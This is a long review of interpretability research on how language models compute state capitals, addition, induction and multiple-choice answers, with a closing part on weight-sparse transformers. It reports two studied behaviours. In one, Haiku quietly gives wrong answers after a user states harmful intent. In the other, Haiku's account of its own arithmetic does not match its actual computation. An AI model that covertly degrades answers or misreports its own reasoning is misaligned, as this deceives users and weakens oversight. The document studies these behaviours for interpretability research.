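The table summarises the evidence for the Texas step in each model.

| Model | Units | Grouping | Separate Texas group? | Main intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | By hand | Yes | Swapping in California gives "Sacramento" |
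| Gemma-2 2B | Transcoder features | By hand, by rules or by a language model | Yes | Swapping in Texas gives "Austin" for 38 to 40 of 49 states |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | By hand | Yes, with two neurons | Suppressing Texas gives another state's capital |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | ADAG | No, merged with Dallas | "Austin" falls from 96.5% to 52.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | Neurons | ADAG | No, merged with Dallas and Austin | "Austin" falls from nearly 100% to 2.6% |

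A comparison within one model also favours transcoders. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to Gemma's neurons, GPT-5 mini put only 22% of them into groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the neuron graphs contained about 148 units on average and the transcoder graphs only 45. The number of grouped units was similar, at 32 and 27. But the missing Vermont group suggests an intermediate step can be harder to recognise in neurons, at least with this labelling method.

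### How much the matching groups prove

Any model that reads "capital", "state" and "Dallas" and answers "Austin" must have some units that respond to those words and some that promote that answer. Four of the six groups found in both Haiku and Llama would therefore appear whatever the mechanism, which makes the match less striking than it seems. Only the other two, "Texas" and "say a capital", are evidence of how the model got from the question to the answer.

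The evidence for a "say a capital" step is strong. Suppressing it had similar effects in Haiku and Llama, and ADAG found comparable groups in Llama and Qwen without searching for them specifically. The evidence for a separate Texas step is good in Haiku and Gemma, but in Llama it depends on two hand-picked neurons and on the neuron that switches capitals to states. Nobody has yet shown this step in Qwen.

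The researchers who repeated the experiment also knew what Lindsey and colleagues had found. With 257 neurons to choose from and loose standards for a match, someone looking for a Texas group has a good chance of finding one. Automation doesn't remove this problem if the input includes the expected answer. In Birardi and Paulo's method, a language model lists the concepts it predicts will matter and writes the extra prompts around them, and several of the prompts for Dallas contain the word "Texas". GPT-5 mini received the question and Gemma's three most likely answers when it grouped the features. It is easy to guess from "Dallas" and "Austin" that the intermediate step is Texas, and GPT-5 mini's training data may well have included the published circuit.

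A test on arithmetic suggests that this matters. Patel and colleagues ran the same method on about 200 addition problems, where the question and answer don't reveal the intermediate steps. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups were named for an arithmetic mechanism, although earlier work had found such a mechanism. Most of the others were named for digits or for numbers in general. Yet the groups did well on an automated test of label fit, in which a model picked out the feature belonging to a group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A high label score therefore shows that the members of a group have something in common, but not that the group explains how the model reached its answer.

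Interventions are a better safeguard, because a wrongly labelled group should not change the answer in the predicted way. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels of the hand-made Gemma groups, none of the 49 swaps worked. This control isn't perfect, because the shuffled groups they activated also had less than a third of the originals' influence. But swaps using the most influential features also did badly, so the choice of features matters. The swaps are good evidence that Gemma's Texas features carry information about Texas, but they can't rule out other mechanisms that the researchers weren't looking for.

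### What a blind replication would require

In a blind replication, the people or models that label the units would not know the question, the answer or the groups found in earlier studies. They would see only the texts that activate each unit and the words it promotes, and they could say that a unit has no clear role. Two labellers working separately would show how much the groups depend on judgement.

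The set would also need to include graphs where the intermediate step should be absent. One control could be "The capital of Texas is", which already names the state. Others could be questions that a model answers from memory or gets wrong. If the labellers reported a hidden intermediate step in these graphs as often as in the Dallas one, the groups would be weak evidence about the mechanism.

The researchers would have to fix the number of groups and the strength of each intervention in advance, and write down the answer they expected from each intervention. They could then compare the results with those from random groups of the same size and total influence. Several parts of this test already exist, and labelling now costs only about five cents for each of Patel and colleagues' graphs of capitals questions. Using a language model as the labeller would need particular care, because it may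 identify the Dallas question from a few descriptions. Less familiar questions would be a better test, especially ones with several possible routes to the answer.

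## Addition and greater-than: single traces and general algorithms

Arithmetic is useful for testing whether the trace of a single prompt generalizes. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run a model on all of them and check whether the mechanism they traced on one sum also explains the others.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The attribution graph splits into parallel paths, one of which computes the last digit. On that path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" lookup feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other paths estimate the size of the answer with varying precision. In the roughest one, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a lookup feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a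 feature for sums near 92.

The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. As long as the estimate is less than 5 from the true answer, the last digit is enough to correct it, so this method doesn't need a separate step for carrying the 1.

When the researchers tested the graph by suppressing the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the later size features but didn't affect the last-digit path. The two kinds of path are therefore largely separate, although the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one of them is disrupted.

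Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it got the answer. Its output described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same lookup and sum features as before, so the explanation did not describe how Haiku had computed the answer.

### From one sum to all 10,000

An operand plot is a grid showing how active a feature is at the equals sign for every sum, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. A feature that responds to the size of one number appears as a stripe, a feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for last digits appears as regularly spaced dots. The "6 plus 9" feature responds when the last digits are 6 and 9, in either order, so its pattern covers 200 of the 10,000 sums. Covering every combination of last digits would take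 55 such patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs a lookup step at all. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose the first number a contributes u(a) and the second number b contributes v(b). Then:

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both brackets on the left to pass the threshold. But then at least one bracket on the right must pass too, so the feature would also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A general sum feature therefore can't be computed from the two numbers without an intermediate step. The same limit applies to any neuron that thresholds a weighted sum, so the need for this step is not just a product of the transcoder.

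The edges in an attribution graph belong to one prompt, but part of each edge comes from a weight that is the same for every prompt:

weight from s to t = (everything s writes to the residual stream before t's layer) · (the direction t detects)

Multiplying this weight by the activity of s gives the part of the edge that stays at one token position. A map of these weights would in principle describe the model on all inputs at once, but millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. One remedy is to scale each weight by how often the two features are active together, but the results then depend heavily on those statistics, and the method handles inhibition poorly.

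For addition, a simpler solution was to keep only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining weights made sense. Features for a particular number feed lookup features, which feed sum features. The "6 plus 9" feature also directly promotes answers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

These weights are the best evidence that the trace of 36 + 59 is one case of a general mechanism, but they leave out the attention paths that carry the two numbers to the equals sign. Neither the weights nor the operand plots measure how many of the 10,000 sums the model could get right using these features alone.

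The lookup features are also useful outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. The researchers picked these cases from texts that activate the feature, so the cases show that Haiku reuses it but not how often it matters.

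### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a similar view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by studying neurons. They examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, focusing on Llama 3 8B. In that model, they first found a component-level circuit with a task faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even when it ranks the right answer slightly below a wrong one.

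Nikankin and colleagues then kept only 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, about 1.5% of the total, and faithfulness remained high. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One, for example, is active on subtraction problems with an answer between 150 and 180 and promotes answers in that range. The researchers call such patterns heuristics and argue that the model gets the right answer by adding up small contributions from many unrelated heuristics.

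An automatic test assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. A neuron matched a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems that fit the heuristic. This standard is fairly loose when there are many heuristics to choose from, so the ablation results are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. A single heuristic is therefore rarely essential even where it applies, because several others usually promote the same answer.

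The same approach helps explain mistakes. When the model got a problem wrong, the matching heuristic neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer than when it got a problem right. A lack of heuristics was not the cause, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons.

The mechanism was also fairly stable during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers followed the heuristics from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they found with good arithmetic, to the final checkpoint at step 143,000. At each checkpoint, neurons that already had their final heuristic accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed.

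### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 10,000 sums. In all three, nine quantities describe much of what the residual stream holds about a number a:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity forms a line, and each pair of the others forms a circle that the number goes around once every time it increases by T. Together they form a generalised helix. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock. On the circle with a period of 10, 36 is 6/10 of a turn and 59 is 9/10 of a turn. These add up to one full turn and 5/10 of another, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with a period of 100, 36/100 and 59/100 of a turn add up to 95/100 of a turn.

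In GPT-J, the model studied in most detail, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14–18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing the first number in a prompt and patching in the model's activity for the original number. Patching in the real activity raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. Activity reconstructed from the helix's nine quantities raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, and the best general-purpose summary with nine quantities raised it by 6.13. They also predicted the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons from the helices of the two numbers and their sum. Replacing the real inputs with these predictions preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

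However, the researchers could not isolate the step that adds the angles. They suspect that the MLP layers use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they did not find that calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama less well than the other two models. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the helix probably leaves out some of the structure in how the models represent numbers.

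### One computation at two levels?

Both studies include GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama, while Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect a real difference between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's neurons, which multiply two inputs together, allow it to use additional methods.

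Otherwise, the accounts are mostly compatible. A neuron that reads from circles can behave exactly like an entry in a lookup table. Suppose its input is:

cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

This equals 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and is at most about 1.81 for any other pair of digits. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron detects only "6 plus 9". The helix would then describe how the model stores numbers, and the heuristics would describe what individual neurons do with them. Ameisen and colleagues also call the two approaches complementary, though some of their features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit the helix.

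The accounts differ on how the model adds two numbers. Adding angles would be a single formula that works for every pair, whereas a collection of heuristics can handle some pairs badly or not at all. The evidence doesn't settle which description is right until someone finds or rules out the angle calculation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

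Transcoders may make the lookup table look more prominent than it is. Placing numbers on a circle takes two shared coordinates, each of which can be positive or negative. A transcoder feature can't be negative, and training penalises each active feature. Describing a position on the circle with separate features for the positive and negative half of each axis would often take two active features. With ten narrow features, one for each last digit, only one would need to be active at a time. A transcoder with millions of features has room for the narrow ones, so its graph would show ten separate detectors where a study of the geometry would find a circle.

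This is a plausible argument rather than a measured effect. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in the models' own neurons without using a transcoder.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

A task with a known circuit allows a more direct check on what transcoder features recover. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that GPT-2 small does this with a set of MLP neurons that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features trained on the same model.

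They made an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the largest effects on the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature directly promoted each possible answer. Using the graph, they found relevant features without the many interventions the original study needed. One feature promotes numbers above about 15 and suppresses smaller ones. It is also active before large prices and percentages, so it isn't specific to dates.

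But many features were less like a general comparison than the original neurons were:

- The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It promotes 62 even when the starting year ends in 90.
- Another works only for starting years from 06 to 14, about 9% of the prompts, and promotes answers between about 10 and 30. A third works only for 11.
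- One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, the opposite of what the task requires.
- Some follow other numerical patterns. One promotes even numbers after odd starting years, and is also active before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire suggests there may be many more narrow features for other starting years. If so, the transcoder has replaced a comparison that works across the whole range with a set of special cases, much like the lookup features for addition. The choice of features could also explain some of the difference, because the researchers selected them using one prompt, while the original study combined results from many. Looking at each feature separately also misses their combined effect. A fairer comparison would add up the contributions of all active features for each starting year and check whether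 the total still separates later years from earlier ones.

Even a complete account of GPT-2 small might not apply to other models, since Xu found that larger models relied on different types of attention head for the same task.

### Other formats and longer numbers

A general explanation of addition should also hold when the same sum appears in a different form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They ranked neurons for each format and selected those important in all three. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 of these neurons per layer recovered nearly all of the 8-billion-parameter model's performance, with attention and the earlier layers left intact. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while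 removing random ones had little effect.

Of the shared addition neurons in that model, 53.9% had the same heuristic label in all three formats. The average across the four operations was 30.6%. But a neuron can have several labels, and the labels for any two formats overlapped by 0.75 on average. So the neurons seem to have similar but not identical functions across formats.

Naganna and colleagues also took addition and subtraction problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed run. This corrected more than 97% of the failures. They conclude that the failures come from how a shared circuit is activated, not from separate circuits. But they copied activity from layer 16 onwards, and the answer is readable in the residual stream by layer 19, so much of the copied activity may simply contain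 the answer. The result shows that the formats use compatible signals late in the model, but it is weaker evidence of where the failed run went wrong.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that treat a number such as 36 as a single token. Rai and colleagues tested addition circuits only in Llama because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. A model that writes an answer one digit at a time must compute each carry before writing the digits that cause it.

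Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 problems that each add three 10-digit numbers. They define a continuous quantity, the carry potential, by adding up the columns to the right of a digit:

carry potential = (sum of next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1. In the last layer, the model's activity changes smoothly with this quantity. Mistakes cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues attribute them to noise that pushes the model's estimate over the boundary. The evidence is mostly from probes and two-dimensional maps of the activity, so it doesn't show how earlier layers calculate the potential.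 But it does suggest that longer sums also depend on a continuous estimate of size, which a graph of separate lookup features could easily obscure.

Tracing is now fast enough to study whole sets of problems. Arora and colleagues used the neuron-based tracing method in ADAG to trace a circuit for each of 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which took about six hours on four GPUs. With a graph for every problem, researchers can count how many sums each neuron contributes to instead of inferring the number from one example.

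## Induction and multiple choice: explaining where attention goes

Attribution graphs and RelP's neuron traces both hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so they can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another, which is most of what needs explaining for some behaviours.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong direct edge from the "Sally" features at the name's first mention to the output "Sally". The edge is accurate but explains very little, because the model could have copied any earlier word and the graph doesn't show why it copied "Sally".

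Elhage and colleagues explained this kind of copying in 2021 in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Their explanation uses two types of head that also appear in the IOI circuit. In this example, a previous-token head would record "Aunt" at the first "Sally", and an induction head at the second "Aunt" would match that record, attend to its position and copy "Sally". A graph with frozen attention includes the copying but not the matching that determines where the induction head attends.

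The coverage scores don't reflect this gap. An edge that passes through frozen attention counts as explained because it starts at a token or feature rather than an error node. A graph with a single edge from "Sally" to "Sally" could therefore have a perfect replacement score.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph shows a direct edge from features for the letter "B" to the output "B", but a model that had picked the letter at random could produce the same edge.

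### An early test in Chinchilla 70B

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to find circuits in a large model, also studied multiple choice. It used Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. A much smaller version would not have worked, because on a standard set of four-option questions the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The 70-billion-parameter version chose it 68% of the time.

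The researchers studied how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, not how it knows which answer is right. They used six topics on which the model does particularly well. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the right letter's logit. Copying the activity of these 45 parts from one prompt into another with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on the new answer.

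An incomplete circuit can pass this test, as it can other tests that restore activity, because the copied activity already contains the results computed by earlier parts of the model. The 45 parts are therefore the last stage of the mechanism, and Lieberum and colleagues traced only some of their inputs.

The most informative group was the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy it. They depend on other heads that attend to the text of the right answer and move information about it to the last position. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads to three dimensions without harming performance. Three is the fewest dimensions in which four labels can be equally far apart, and the keys did form a tetrahedron.

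The researchers guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second option". If so, changing the labels shouldn't matter. Changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference, but when random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

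The tools for finding important heads worked in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the explanation of what those heads compute was only partly right, even for the same kind of question with different labels.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing information to attribution graphs. Like ACC++, their method splits the score that a head gives to a pair of words. Instead of directions in the head's own weights, it uses features from a sparse autoencoder, which come with descriptions. The score becomes a sum over pairs, each with one feature from the current word (the query side) and one from the earlier word (the key side):

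score = sum over pairs of (activity of query feature) × (activity of key feature) × (strength of that pair in this head)

There are also terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoder misses.

Suppose a query feature has an activity of 2, a key feature has an activity of 3, and the head's weights give the pair a strength of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The head then gives a word with this key feature about 20 times as much attention as an otherwise identical word without it, because attention weights grow exponentially with the score.

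A model has many heads, so researchers also need to know which ones matter for a particular edge. Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading" for each:

head loading = (attention weight) × (activity of source) × (activity of target) × (how strongly the head turns the source feature into the target feature)

This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can span several layers and pass through a different head in each. With 20 heads per layer, an edge has 21 options at each layer, including skipping it, which gives 21³ = 9,261 combinations over three layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through at most one head at a time.

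For the Aunt Sally prompt, the new graph contains both steps of induction. At the first "Sally", query-side features for a first name match key-side features for a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads then copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The steps resemble those that Elhage and colleagues described, but the match depends on the kind of word as well as the exact word.

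To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in the relevant heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, perhaps because later heads compensate. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

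Even this account is simplified. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", two matches lead to "Sue". One pairs "Mary" with "the word after Mary", and the other pairs two features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues saw several more kinds of match contribute to the same scores.

On the World War II question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. They always have some tendency to attend to correct answers, and it is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving the "correct answer" features from option B to another option changed which answer the model gave.

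Haiku and Chinchilla both have heads that select the right option, but Haiku seems to do this last step differently. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads attend to the labels, and Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the model was not storing each label with its answer text and reading it from there. In Haiku, the heads attend to positions in or just after the answer text and copy a label stored there.

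### Checking an answer without computing it

The case for tracing attention is clearest when the difference between two answers arises in the attention heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but differences between those inputs don't explain why the answers differ.

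Different heads carry the edge depending on whether the colour fits "banana". Kamath and colleagues found "concordance" heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when it fits, and "discordance" heads, which do so when it doesn't. When they swapped a "yellow" feature for a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the heads' attention shifted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

Some of the same heads help check sums. When Haiku is asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, a feature for numbers separated by 5 is active at "23", and the heads compare it with the "5" earlier in the prompt. It isn't clear that Haiku computes 23 itself and compares it with the stated total. The lookup features that produce the answer to 36 + 59 may therefore play little part in checking a given answer, even though both tasks involve addition.

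### What the extra detail costs

In graphs built from residual-stream autoencoders, unlike those built from transcoders, edges that pass through an MLP layer are not linear, so they may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt under study. The researchers accepted this because the two alternatives they tried accumulated larger errors across layers, and error nodes then dominated the graphs.

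The World War II graph suggests that the "correct answer" features come from combining "1945" with "end of World War II", but error nodes still hide how information from the question reaches the answer. So the graph explains how Haiku picks the option marked as correct better than it explains how that option came to be marked.

The method also explains the score for one pair of words at a time, but how much a head attends to a word depends on the scores of all the earlier words. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers the scores of other names. The data include these negative terms, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand. The Aunt Sally analysis also ignores word order, which would matter if the text had mentioned two aunts.

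### Why Haiku gives wrong answers after a harmful request

Anthropic's researchers then used query-key attribution on a safety-related behaviour, as described in *Circuits Updates* (November 2025). Haiku answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give. If Haiku always chose the wrong option to mislead the user, its accuracy would be close to zero. The model could still answer some questions consistently wrong without the average showing it.

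The added statement mostly doesn't change which option the model treats as true. The "correct answer" feature was weaker than usual, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The heads themselves often attended more to the wrong option, so the interference happens before any later part of the model could reverse their choice.

They traced it to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. In the heads that select the answer, this feature on the query side combines with "harm detection" features on the key side to lower the attention score. The usual match between "correct answer" and the need for a multiple-choice answer still raises the score. Because these effects compete, both options end up with similar scores, and the wrong one often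 scores slightly higher.

Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is stronger evidence that the feature works through attention. The researchers also compared the interaction between refusal and harm features with 1,000 random pairs of features in one head. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. That figure alone would be weak evidence, because a model with millions of features has many pairs at least that extreme.

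The explanation is incomplete on the key side. If harm features on the right option lower its score, suppressing them there should restore the right answer, but this did not work consistently. Adding the harm feature to the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, so suppressing one feature is not enough. They also found that the autoencoder's error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they had not worked out.

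Anthropic compares these findings to preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The researchers identified the refusal feature and tested it on the same 129 questions, so testing it on new questions would be a useful check. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, still scored 100% with the harmful statements included. Assistant training may have created the mechanism or applied an existing one to a new situation.

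Still, this type of behaviour matters for oversight, and a graph with frozen attention could not have explained it. Such a graph could show the wrong letter reaching the output, but not the refusal feature that changed where the heads attended.

### What the same heads do on other text

The researchers called the heads in this study "answer selection" heads because of what they do on multiple-choice questions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines one of them on ordinary text, using a tool of the same name that shows where a head attends across a large collection of texts and which pairs of features drive its attention scores. None of the examples on which this head was most active were multiple-choice questions.

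The head also helps Haiku classify the sentiment of a text and continue a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, key-side features mark content as relevant, query-side features indicate that the model is about to produce matching content, and the head copies what is stored at the marked position. Selecting an answer seems to be one use of a more general ability to repeat something from the context.

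The features differ in each case, so the head might instead have many functions that follow the same pattern. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that came out in a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in contexts broader than multiple choice, although they were nearly unrelated before the head processed them. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example.

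Another head has several unrelated functions. Earlier work had studied its role in measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also connects the pieces of long words and of years such as 1776, which Haiku's tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". Individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

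Specially written prompts can make an attention head's function look cleaner than it is. One test used 185 sentences, each listing five cities as "all cities in" one country when one of them was in another country. In 98% of the sentences, a third head made the country's name attend more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But many of the ordinary texts that activate this head don't clearly fit the pattern, and some aren't about places.

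Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general. Names such as "S-inhibition head" and "name-mover" should therefore be read as describing what a head does in sentences about Mary and John. A circuit named after a task may consist mostly of parts that the model uses for many other things. That can help an explanation generalise, because the same mechanism may work in situations the researchers never tested. But disabling the circuit could also damage unrelated abilities, which tests on the original task would not detect.

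HeadVis makes it easier to check how an attention head behaves on general text before naming it after a task. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Replacing attention with sparse units

Query-key attribution explains the attention scores of the model's own heads. A more ambitious approach replaces attention with sparse units, as transcoders do for MLP layers. Some projects do not go this far. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a sparse replacement for Pythia-70M that computes nearly everything itself but takes its attention patterns from the original model, which the author calls a deficiency.

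In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described an attempt to replace both the attention and the MLP layers of GPT-2. It uses one set of transcoders for queries and keys, another for the values that heads copy, and a third for the MLP layers. For each head, the query and key transcoders build approximations from a small number of features:

approximate query = constant + sum of (activity of feature) × (what it adds to this head's query)

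approximate score = (approximate query) · (approximate key) / 8

The key has the same form as the query. The 8 is the usual scaling factor for GPT-2's heads, the square root of their 64 dimensions. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in later layers. With 15 active features on each side, a score is the sum of 225 terms, one for each pair of features, plus the terms involving constants. Researchers could list all the pairs, but a single prompt involves many heads and many pairs of words, so they would still need to select the important ones.

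*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition (2025)* instead uses Lorsa, which replaces a layer's heads with a larger set of sparsely active attention units. Combining Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model produced a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviours. Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B also use Lorsa for their attention units.

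Luger and colleagues explain why attention is harder to split up than an MLP layer. A neuron adds a multiple of one direction to the residual stream, while a head can write many different directions depending on what it attends to. Each Lorsa unit writes only one direction. Copying "Sally", "Sue" and every other word requires a different output for each, so Lorsa has to divide a single copying head among many units. The computation that determines where each unit attends also remains about as complex as in an ordinary head.

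## Models trained or shrunk to make their circuits readable

Ordinary training does not reward simple computations, so a more detailed tracing method often just produces a graph too large to read. Some researchers instead train a model to have fewer connections, or study one small enough to write out in full.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

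The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they trained an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node left on, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. A node is one neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

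They ablated everything outside the circuit by setting it to its average over general training text, not over the task's own prompts. This is demanding because the circuit can't rely on information that all the prompts share. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so activation patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

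On average, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the rest of the model could not do it as well.

### A complete circuit for closing a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

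At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer become active. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it indicates that a string starts there. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Because the head's query is effectively constant, at the end of the string the head attends to the position with the strongest key, which is the opening mark, and copies the value from there. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

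This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the model. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things on general text, so the account is complete for the task but doesn't cover everything those nodes do.

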